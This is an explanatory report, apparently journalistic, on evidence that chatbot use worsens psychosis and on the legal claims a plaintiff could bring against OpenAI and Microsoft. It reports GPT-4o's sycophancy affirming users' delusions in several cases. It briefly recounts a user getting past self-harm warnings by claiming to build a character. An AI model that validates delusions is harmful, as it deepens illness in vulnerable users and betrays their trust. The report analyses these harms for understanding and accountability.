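Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at UCSF, reported in 2025 that he had treated 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms connected to long chatbot use. Most were young adults with existing vulnerabilities, and their symptoms included delusions, hallucinations and disorganized thinking. His count fits the claim that chatbots worsen illness in vulnerable people, but there is no comparison group of similar patients who did not use chatbots. UCSF (2026) reports that Joseph Pierre, the lead author on Ms. A's case, has seen a handful of such patients. Both men work at UCSF, so some of their patients could be the same people.

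Support groups have collected far more accounts, but with less medical detail. According to Chandra and colleagues, the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who say a chatbot harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases. More than 60% of its members reportedly had no history of mental illness. If that figure were reliable, it would be important evidence that chatbots can make healthy people ill.

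However, a person can have no diagnosis and still be at risk. Pierre and colleagues warn that press accounts of previously healthy people may miss problems that a careful clinical history would uncover, including undiagnosed mood disorders, drug use, a family history of psychosis and recent trauma. People also join a support group because they already blame a chatbot. Outside evidence supports some users' accounts. Journalists had investigated the events in some of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analyzed, and their reporting matched the logs. Those users probably didn't invent their stories, but the match doesn't show why they became ill.

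### Searches of health records

Two teams have searched health records, which have two advantages over support groups as a source of evidence. Clinicians wrote them before the research began, and the records include patients who never blamed a chatbot.

The Danish team, which included Østergaard, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) reports 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often worse or more fixed delusions, but also suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had written about a chatbot. The researchers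 say they have not shown a direct causal link. Some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

An American team published a more detailed search in October 2026. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, examined records from 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched for AI-related keywords, kept patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and read the notes. This left 73 people, whom they divided into three groups:

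- 28 whose chatbot use appeared to worsen their psychosis, or about 1 in 7,700 of all the patients.
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.
- 17 who had used AI for something ordinary, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 whose psychosis appeared to worsen, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of the ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to harmful chatbot conversations early in a psychotic illness.

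A patient having a first psychotic episode was not necessarily healthy beforehand. Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. Since only four had no outpatient treatment, at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients had received it. The researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases and as a catalyst, meaning that it set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy, in only three. In six, AI had become the subject of the delusion.

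These results are much stronger evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis in vulnerable people than that they make healthy people ill. But the researchers assigned the categories by their own judgment from clinical notes, using a scheme that nobody has clinically validated. Clinicians may also ask more about a patient's recent life during a first episode, which would make them more likely to record chatbot use.

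The study gives limited support to the specific accusation against GPT-4o. Of the 28 harmful interactions, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released that model in May 2024. But more than half of the months searched came after the release, and ChatGPT gained many users during that time. The dates also don't show which model a patient used. Bergson and colleagues note that the timing coincides with GPT-4o's documented sycophancy but say their design cannot establish causation.

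### When the illness comes first

Schizophrenia and related disorders usually begin with a prodrome, an early phase of milder symptoms. It typically occurs between the late teens and the mid-twenties. Someone in this phase may stop seeing friends, stay up at night and search for the meaning of odd experiences, all of which could lead to long conversations with a chatbot. The family may then think the chatbot started an illness that was already developing.

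*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites research showing that, even before chatbots existed, people in a first episode of psychosis often typed questions about their delusional perceptions into search engines early on. They can now ask a chatbot instead, which, unlike a search engine, may agree with them.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. He began spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot only after that. The chatbot can't have caused the delusions he already had, but it could have affected how well he recovered.

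The best survey evidence on heavy use comes from Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026). In July 2025 they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 952 gave usable answers. Respondents completed a standard questionnaire on 21 early signs of psychosis and how distressing they were. A high score means a clinician would be more likely to find the person at risk, but it is not a diagnosis.

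Among the 846 people who had used generative AI, 22.0% of those at elevated risk used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of those at low risk. The elevated-risk group was also more likely to see AI as a therapist (46.5% against 22.0%) and to report discovering "hidden or secret truths" through it (17.8% against 3.6%). The groups did not differ clearly in session length.

Reverse causation would produce this pattern, but so would frequent use making symptoms worse, or loneliness leading to both frequent use and worse symptoms. The survey was done at a single point in time, and Buck and Maheux say that it cannot show which came first. People who had used AI scored about the same on the risk questionnaire as people who never had, which is evidence against a large effect on the average user. However, an effect on a small number of heavy users could easily not show up in that average.

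Researchers would have to measure people's symptoms before they became heavy users and follow them over time to separate the explanations. If illness only leads to heavy use, symptoms should rise before use does. If chatbots also cause harm, heavy users should do worse than lighter users who started with similar symptoms.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Several psychiatrists object to the term "AI psychosis" because many of the reported cases involve delusions but not hallucinations or disordered thinking. A man who is convinced he has discovered a new kind of mathematics, but hears no voices and speaks coherently, may have a serious problem without fitting the usual picture of a psychotic illness. The term can also suggest that AI causes a new disease, which nobody has shown.

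One reply is that delusions alone can be enough for a diagnosis of psychosis. The 19-year-old whom Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe denied having hallucinations and showed no formal thought disorder, yet his doctors diagnosed psychosis. Another reply is that some patients have the other features too. Ms. A had racing, disorganized thoughts, and the 13-year-old girl heard voices. None of the 28 patients in the Vanderbilt study had a main diagnosis of delusional disorder, in which delusions are the main symptom, while seven had schizophrenia and seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. However, Bergson and colleagues included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so their figures can't show how many other people develop delusions alone.

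Researchers have responded by choosing more careful terms. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without specifying a diagnosis. Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses the popular term only as a description and makes no causal claim. Even "AI-associated psychosis" can imply more than the evidence supports. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, argues that the evidence on AI-associated psychosis can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

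A related objection is that the phenomenon isn't new. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. Psychiatric writing from 1919 described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them. On this view, a delusion about ChatGPT may show only that ChatGPT is now part of everyday life.

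Pierre and colleagues accept that technology has long supplied the content of delusions, but they see Ms. A's case as different because ChatGPT answered her questions about her brother and gave her new reasons to believe. A person may believe that a television presenter is speaking to her in code, but the presenter can't hear her and adapt the broadcast. Carlbring and Andersson concede that a chatbot's sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking, so the two sides disagree more about how new the danger is than about how it arises.

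### How many cases would occur by chance?

So many people use ChatGPT that some will develop psychosis during a period of heavy use even if the chatbot has no effect on them. Published rates of psychosis allow a rough estimate of how many.

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of how often adults develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. Their overall estimate was 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people per year, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.0 to 31.7. By late 2025, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. If they fell ill at the same rate as the people in those studies, the expected numbers would be:

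- In a year: 800,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 212,800
- In five weeks: 212,800 × 35 / 365 ≈ 20,400

The confidence interval gives a range of about 16,900 to 24,300 for the five weeks, but the real uncertainty is wider. Jongsma and colleagues included people aged 18 to 64, and almost four-fifths of the studies came from Europe, while ChatGPT's users live all over the world and include teenagers. Rates also varied about tenfold between settings. The estimate counts only first episodes, so relapses would add more.

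Most of those 20,400 people would not be heavy users. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of users, or 8 million people, talk to ChatGPT for hours a day. About 200 of them would have a first episode in any five weeks by chance. Over a year, more than 2,100 would, about seven times the number of cases the Human Line Project had documented. Many of them would have chat logs full of their delusions, because people talk to chatbots about what is on their minds. A few hundred reports of psychosis after heavy use therefore don't prove that chatbots cause it.

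A real effect could also easily go unnoticed in these numbers. If heavy use doubled the risk, about 400 heavy users would fall ill in five weeks instead of 200. The additional 200 or so would otherwise have stayed well during those weeks, but they would raise the total among all users by only 1%, far too little to detect given the uncertainty in the estimate.

Detecting whether heavy chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis would take a large study. Among 100,000 heavy users followed for a year, researchers would expect about 27 first episodes if chatbot use had no effect and 53 if it doubled the risk. They would also have to compare heavy users with people who started at similar risk, because the same gap could appear if emerging psychosis led people to use chatbots more.

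Neither calculation can show whether chatbot use caused Lantieri's psychotic episode, which would take evidence about her own life. In the doubled-risk example, half of the heavy users who became ill would have become ill anyway, but the totals don't show which half. Lantieri could belong to either group, and the true effect could be much larger or smaller than in the example.

### What could help explain one person's episode

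Texts, emails and the memories of family and coworkers could show whether Lantieri was expressing strange beliefs before the five weeks began. If she was, the chatbot may have worsened her illness but is unlikely to have started it. A sudden change soon after heavy use began would fit her allegation better, though it could also be a coincidence.

Lost sleep is harder to interpret, because it could be either a rival explanation for the psychosis or part of the harm. Ms. A's first long stretch without sleep came from her job, but she spent the next sleepless night talking to GPT-4o. If a chatbot keeps someone awake and the lost sleep helps bring on psychosis, the chatbot is still part of the cause. The times of Lantieri's messages could show whether she was chatting through the night, and other records might show whether she was already sleeping badly.

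Hospital drug tests and prescription records could point to another cause, such as stimulants, or help rule one out. A personal or family history of psychosis or bipolar disorder would make it more likely that she was already vulnerable, but it would not rule out the chatbot as a cause, because Østergaard thought vulnerable people were most at risk. The law doesn't require a chatbot to be the only cause, as the next section explains. A later episode without any chatbot use would suggest an underlying illness. A lasting recovery after she stopped using it would fit a temporary trigger, though brief psychotic episodes can also resolve on their own.

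The chat logs may be the most useful evidence, because they could show whether Lantieri or GPT-4o first raised the ideas that became her delusions. They could also show whether GPT-4o challenged her beliefs, told her to hide them, or supplied details she later repeated to doctors. If she already had a fully formed delusion when the chats began and GPT-4o questioned it, her claim would be much weaker.

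Medical notes that don't mention a chatbot would prove little. The Danish student told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but the staff did not ask further. His psychiatrist read the full log only months after he had left the hospital, and on that basis changed the diagnosis to a manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

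## What would she have to prove under California law?

Lantieri would have to prove that OpenAI did something the law treats as wrongful, such as selling a badly designed product or acting carelessly, and that this was a substantial factor in causing her injuries. She would have to show that each part is more likely true than not. Causation is probably the hardest part to prove, but a judge could end some claims much earlier by ruling that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

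Lantieri's exact claims are unconfirmed. Plaintiffs in similar suits usually accuse OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. She seems to have sued in time, since California generally allows two years from an injury to sue and OpenAI had released GPT-4o less than two years before she filed.

### Product or service

A company that sells a defective product in California is liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if the company was careful. This rule, called strict liability, applies to products but not to services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated San Francisco proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the judge agrees that ChatGPT is a service, Lantieri could still sue for negligence, but she would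 have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

The older ruling most useful to OpenAI is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a federal appeals court held that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. Two people had used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, picked poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher. The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. They distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. They also said that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product.

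OpenAI can compare ChatGPT's replies to the mushroom book, and Lantieri can compare ChatGPT to the chart. *Winter* doesn't bind California's state courts, but they may find it persuasive.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had shot himself moments after messaging one of them. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, characters with human mannerisms, and no way for users to report problems or exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the conversations may have ultimately harmed the boy,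 but that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

*Garcia* gives Lantieri limited support. Conway applied Florida law and assumed the mother's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage. She later refused to let the defendants appeal early. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case. As a result, no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

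It is also unclear which side of Conway's line sycophancy falls on. OpenAI can argue that an over-agreeable reply harms someone only through what it says, so the complaint is about ideas. Lantieri can answer that sycophancy is a tendency to agree with any idea. GPT-4o encouraged Ms. A's belief about her dead brother, and ChatGPT affirmed the Danish student's belief in a secret resistance movement. The messages had only the chatbot's agreement in common. On this view, the flaw is in how OpenAI trained the model, not in any particular opinion.

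Plaintiffs' lawyers already write their complaints with this distinction in mind. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), on behalf of a 34-year-old Californian, calls GPT-4o a "defective product" and asks for safeguards against "design-based harms".

Courts in California have disagreed about how to decide whether social media counts as a product. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a state judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product. That year, a federal judge in the state declined to classify whole platforms and considered their features one at a time. If the San Francisco judge takes the feature-by-feature approach, ChatGPT's memory or its safeguards for long conversations might count as products even if the wording of its replies doesn't.

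### Two tests of a defective design

If ChatGPT is a product, jurors can find its design defective under either of two tests. The California Supreme Court set them out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an injury to the operator of a construction loader.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product doesn't perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The plaintiff has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In many other states the plaintiff carries the whole burden. Jurors consider:

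- how serious the possible harm is and how likely it is to occur
- whether a safer design was feasible
- how much that design would have cost
- what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users

*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) restricted the consumer expectations test. A driver broke her ankles when a wheel of her Camaro collapsed in a crash, and she blamed the car's design. The court said consumers may expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight, but they don't know from everyday experience how a wheel assembly should hold up in a particular collision. It held that jurors who need technical evidence to judge a design should use the risk-benefit test.

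Lantieri would want the simpler consumer expectations test. Her lawyers could say that anyone who uses a chatbot expects it not to tell a frightened person that the neighbors really are sending coded messages. OpenAI could answer that ordinary people have no settled expectation of how a language model should handle an emerging delusion, because the answer depends on psychiatry and on what training can achieve. Either argument could succeed. An extreme conversation log would strengthen Lantieri's argument, while a gradual drift over five weeks would strengthen OpenAI's.

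### Would a safer design have been feasible?

Under the risk-benefit test, Lantieri's lawyers would probably point to a specific alternative design, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained not to endorse delusions, paired with a separate program that reads the whole conversation and prompts more cautious replies when a user seems to be losing touch with reality. The chatbot could still be warm, acknowledging the person's fear without confirming the reason for it.

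There is some evidence that OpenAI could have built this. It replaced the most flattering version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025. GPT-5 and a competitor's model, Claude Sonnet 4, both scored much better than GPT-4o on psychosis-bench. But Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have done in 2024. California's rules of evidence may help Lantieri. A plaintiff generally can't use a company's later improvements to prove it was negligent, but *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) allows such evidence in strict liability cases.

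OpenAI would point to the drawbacks. A program that watches for delusions will also flag novelists, religious people and users who are joking. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 involves a user who is losing touch with reality, and that the program catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would flag:

- correctly: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
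- wrongly: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

About 11 flags in 12 would be mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag does. Ending the conversation would annoy many people who are well, but most of them might not notice if a flag only made the next reply less likely to accept the user's claims. OpenAI could also argue that many users valued GPT-4o's manner, since they objected when it disappeared.

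Her case is also harder to prove because nobody writes a language model's replies in advance. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words. A plaintiff therefore can't point to a faulty line of code, but she may not need to. In its own account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI identified training signals that it believed had made the model more sycophantic, and it found a remedy without tracing each flattering sentence to its source.

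### Failure to warn

A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker doesn't warn of a hidden danger. For strict liability, Lantieri would have to prove that:

- experts knew of the risk, or could have known of it from generally accepted science, when OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to her
- the risk was substantial when people used ChatGPT in a foreseeable way
- ordinary users would not have recognized it
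- OpenAI didn't adequately warn them
- the missing warning was a substantial factor in her injuries

If she sues for negligent failure to warn, she has to show that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger and that a reasonable company would have warned of it.

The timing of Lantieri's five weeks matters for the first element. Østergaard had raised the possibility in 2023, but he had no verified cases, and a hypothesis is not generally accepted science. By May 2, 2025, OpenAI had written that a flattering chatbot could raise mental health concerns. If Lantieri's five weeks came after that, she could much more easily argue that OpenAI knew enough to warn users. ChatGPT has long carried a notice that it can make mistakes, but a user could read that as a warning about wrong dates or bad arithmetic, not about a risk to their mental health.

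She would also have to show that a warning would have changed what happened. In *Garcia*, Conway let the warning claim proceed because the mother said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. Conway didn't require her to show a history of obeying warnings, though under Florida law a person who never read a product's label usually can't claim that a warning missing from it caused the harm.

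Timing makes it harder to show that a warning would have helped an adult who became psychotic. A warning before the first conversation might have led Lantieri to stop early or helped a relative recognize the signs. By the fourth week, a warning might have had no effect, because a person with a delusion can interpret even a warning as proof of it.

### Negligence and the social media verdict

To prove negligence, Lantieri would have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this caused her injuries. She could win on this claim even if the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service.

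California law starts from the rule that everyone must use ordinary care to avoid injuring others. Courts make exceptions for policy reasons, after weighing factors such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. In *Garcia*, Conway found that the company had a duty because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control that risk. She rejected the argument that it had taken custody of the boy in the way a hospital takes custody of a patient.

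In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI disputes that it has such a duty. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be weaker against Lantieri. The Florida victims were people a user attacked, whereas Lantieri was the user, and OpenAI could see her side of the conversation. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, by the lawyer Gary Rinkerman (2026), still treats the duty to identify at-risk or ill-intentioned users as an open question and describes "whether and to what extent" chatbot providers must detect likely misuse as a core issue.

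To show carelessness, Lantieri's lawyers could cite OpenAI's admission that its release tests for the April 2025 update did not measure sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk. They would still need to connect that lapse to the weeks when she used the model.

The most encouraging precedent for this claim is a March 25, 2026 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube. The jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had struggled with depression and anxiety. Redmond reports that both companies planned to appeal. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026).

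In 2023 the judge in that litigation, Carolyn Kuhl, had dismissed the strict product liability claims because she did not consider social media platforms to be products, but she let negligence claims go forward. The verdict therefore shows that a plaintiff can persuade a California jury that software design injured her mind without proving that the software is a product. It doesn't bind any other court, and Lantieri's case could be harder to make because a lawyer can criticize endless scrolling without mentioning what any post said, but would struggle to describe GPT-4o's alleged defect without quoting its words.

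To win punitive damages, Lantieri would have to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for the rest of her case.

### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can base an "unlawful" claim on a violation of another law. Redmond reports that Chesterton's lawyers allege OpenAI broke California's rules against practicing psychotherapy without a license. To win on this claim, they would have to persuade a judge that a general-purpose chatbot was practicing psychotherapy when it talked to her about her mind.

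Only a person who has lost money or property because of the practice can sue under this law, so Lantieri's right to sue could depend on whether she paid for ChatGPT. A subscriber could point to her monthly fee, but a free user might have no such loss. A judge can order a company to return money or change its conduct but can't award damages for an injury, so for Lantieri the claim would mainly be a way to seek changes to ChatGPT.

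### The substantial-factor test

For every claim over her injuries, she would have to prove causation. Under California's standard jury instruction, a cause must be a substantial factor in the harm, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to it. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. OpenAI could therefore be liable if lost sleep, family stress and GPT-4o's replies together brought on the episode.

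In most cases, conduct isn't a substantial factor in causing harm if the same harm would have happened without it. The comparison here is between the GPT-4o that Lantieri used and the same chatbot without the defect. If she would have become just as ill using a more careful chatbot that questioned her ideas, the defect didn't cause her injuries. Lawyers could send her messages to a safer model to see how its replies differ, but they couldn't test how she would have reacted to those replies.

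Lantieri would need a medical expert to testify that the chatbot caused her episode to a reasonable medical probability, which means more likely than not, because jurors can't determine that from common experience. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), judges must exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation. OpenAI would probably argue that any expert opinion linking chatbots to psychosis is speculative, because researchers have not established that chatbots cause it.

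Statistics can show how large an effect she would need if she had nothing else to rely on. Suppose heavy use of an over-agreeable chatbot multiplies the risk of a first psychotic episode by *R*. Among heavy users who become ill, the share who would otherwise have stayed well is (*R* − 1)/*R*:

- If *R* is 1.5, the share is 33%.
- If *R* is 2, it is 50%.
- If *R* is 3, it is 67%.

It is more likely than not that the chatbot made the difference for a given person only if *R* is above 2. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning under California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects. No published study gives a value of *R* for chatbots.

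Lantieri doesn't have to rely on statistics alone. Her expert could use her records to rule out other possible causes one at a time. Her chat log might also show GPT-4o introducing an idea on Monday that she repeated to a doctor on Friday. Such evidence could raise the probability that GPT-4o caused her psychosis well above what the average risk would suggest, although a judge might still want some proof that chatbots can cause psychosis at all.

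Since 2024, when a plaintiff's expert must testify to a reasonable medical probability, a defense expert who proposes a different cause must meet the same standard. OpenAI's expert therefore couldn't just list sleeplessness, medication and family history as possible causes of the episode. The expert could still testify that the evidence is too weak to identify any cause, which may be OpenAI's best medical argument.

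Lantieri must also prove that the episode caused her injuries. If she hurt herself on purpose, OpenAI could argue that her own decision broke the chain of causation. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California ruling on suicide, suggests that OpenAI would remain liable if its negligence caused a mental illness that produced an impulse she couldn't control, but generally not if she understood the act and could have refrained from it.

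### Earlier illness

Under the eggshell skull rule, a defendant who is liable for an injury must pay for all of the harm, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. A careless driver who bumps someone with an unusually thin skull pays for the whole fracture, even though most people would only have been bruised. The rule also covers psychological vulnerability. If Lantieri had a family history of bipolar disorder and GPT-4o's replies set off an episode that most users would never have had, OpenAI could not use her vulnerability to reduce what it owes.

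But she can't recover damages for an illness she already had. If she was already delusional and the chatbot made her worse, the jury should award damages only for the worsening. Doctors may struggle to separate the worsening from the earlier illness, especially if they first saw her after the five weeks.

The rule also doesn't help her prove that OpenAI did anything wrong. Jurors applying the consumer expectations test would consider what an ordinary user expects, and OpenAI could say that ChatGPT is safe for nearly everyone. Her lawyers would reply that a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that many of them will be prone to psychosis, and should design for them.

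The two sides are likely to argue over how much of her past the jury should hear. In September 2026, before the next round of social media trials in California, the companies and the teenage plaintiffs disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

OpenAI has already made earlier illness a central part of its defense in the Raine case. In its November 2025 answer, it said that Adam Raine had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. It also said that he had looked for information about suicide on another AI platform and a website, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. No court has found these allegations proved.

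### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. If someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the person who posted it but not Facebook. OpenAI could argue that the user supplies the delusion and that the model learned its language from other people's writing. But ChatGPT composes its own replies, and the law doesn't protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls the defense "highly unlikely" to succeed.

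Plaintiffs have also avoided Section 230 by challenging a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The parents' complaint was about the feature itself, not anything a user had posted.

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes, and compared its output to video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human has made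 an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to an AI tool.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis "cursory" and notes that for decades courts have used the First Amendment to bar similar claims against other media. In one of those cases, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music.

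Lantieri's lawyers could cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) in reply. A Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a roving disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and said the First Amendment doesn't excuse physical injury just because words caused it. The station was urging identifiable listeners to act at that moment. A chatbot also addresses a particular person, answering her about her own life, whereas Osbourne's songs were the same for everyone. But many of GPT-4o's replies may have encouraged a belief rather than an act, which would make Lantieri's case harder to win than *Weirum*.

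Both sides risk undercutting their own arguments. If OpenAI calls ChatGPT's replies its own protected expression, it weakens any claim under Section 230 that others supplied them. If Lantieri's lawyers stress that OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4o to agree with people, they strengthen her design claim, but they also suggest that people chose what the chatbot would express, which could help OpenAI argue that the replies are protected.

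### Terms of use, misuse and shared fault

In its answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms of use by using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". It said he got around the chatbot's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". It added that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

The California Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a seller can't use a contract to escape strict liability for a defective product, so a company's terms can't defeat that kind of claim. State law also prevents companies from excusing themselves in advance from liability for fraud or deliberate injury. Terms can offer more protection against an ordinary negligence claim. OpenAI's American terms have also included an arbitration clause, which could move a dispute from a jury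 to a private arbitrator. Whether OpenAI has invoked that clause against Lantieri is unconfirmed.

Misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would have difficulty showing that about a person who confided strange ideas to a chatbot that invites conversation about anything. Nothing known about Lantieri's use suggests that she tricked the model, as OpenAI says Adam did. If her log shows that she asked GPT-4o to play along with a story, OpenAI would have a better argument.

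A plaintiff's misuse of a product can reduce her damages even if the misuse was foreseeable. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, and *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) extended this rule to strict liability. If a jury set Lantieri's damages at $2 million and found her 25% at fault, she would receive $1.5 million. OpenAI might say that she ignored advice to see a doctor or stopped taking prescribed medication. Her lawyers would answer that much of this happened after she had lost touch with reality, when she could hardly protect herself. Repeated suggestions in the log that she seek help would support OpenAI's argument, but jurors might give them little weight if the same replies also endorsed her delusions.

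### Blaming the AI

A California law, AB 316, removed another possible defense when it took effect on January 1, 2026. If a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm, a defendant that developed, modified or used the system can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously. This means OpenAI couldn't avoid liability by arguing that GPT-4o generated its responses autonomously.

The law still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI could argue that no one could have predicted a particular reply. That argument is close to the defense the law forbids, but it concerns what the company could have known. Lantieri sued after the law took effect, but her conversations may have taken place before then, so the parties could dispute whether the law covers them.

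### Chatbot rulings in 2026

Searches found no 2026 decision on whether a chatbot is a product and no ruling on a demurrer in the coordinated proceeding. Judges have let other suits over chatbots continue on different grounds.

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg in California refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that OpenAI based its request on overlapping cases in state court, but Seeborg found the overlap insufficient. He was deciding which court should hear the dispute and did not rule on OpenAI's liability.

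In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements made by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling shows that a company may have to defend in court what its model writes. But defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a model that agrees with a user's delusion has a design defect.

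The Florida State University case could produce a more relevant ruling. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, and that in October 2026 the widow of a man killed in the shooting argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company.

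## Why is Microsoft a defendant?

Lantieri's reasons for suing Microsoft are unconfirmed. She may be making the same accusation as the estate of Suzanne Adams, which alleged three months earlier that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing OpenAI had cut safety testing short. No court has found that accusation proved.

Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and supplied computers for ChatGPT, but an investor or a cloud host isn't ordinarily liable for another company's product. Lantieri would have to show that Microsoft belonged to the chain of businesses that brought ChatGPT to consumers, that it was careless in its own part of the release, or that the two companies ran ChatGPT as a joint business.

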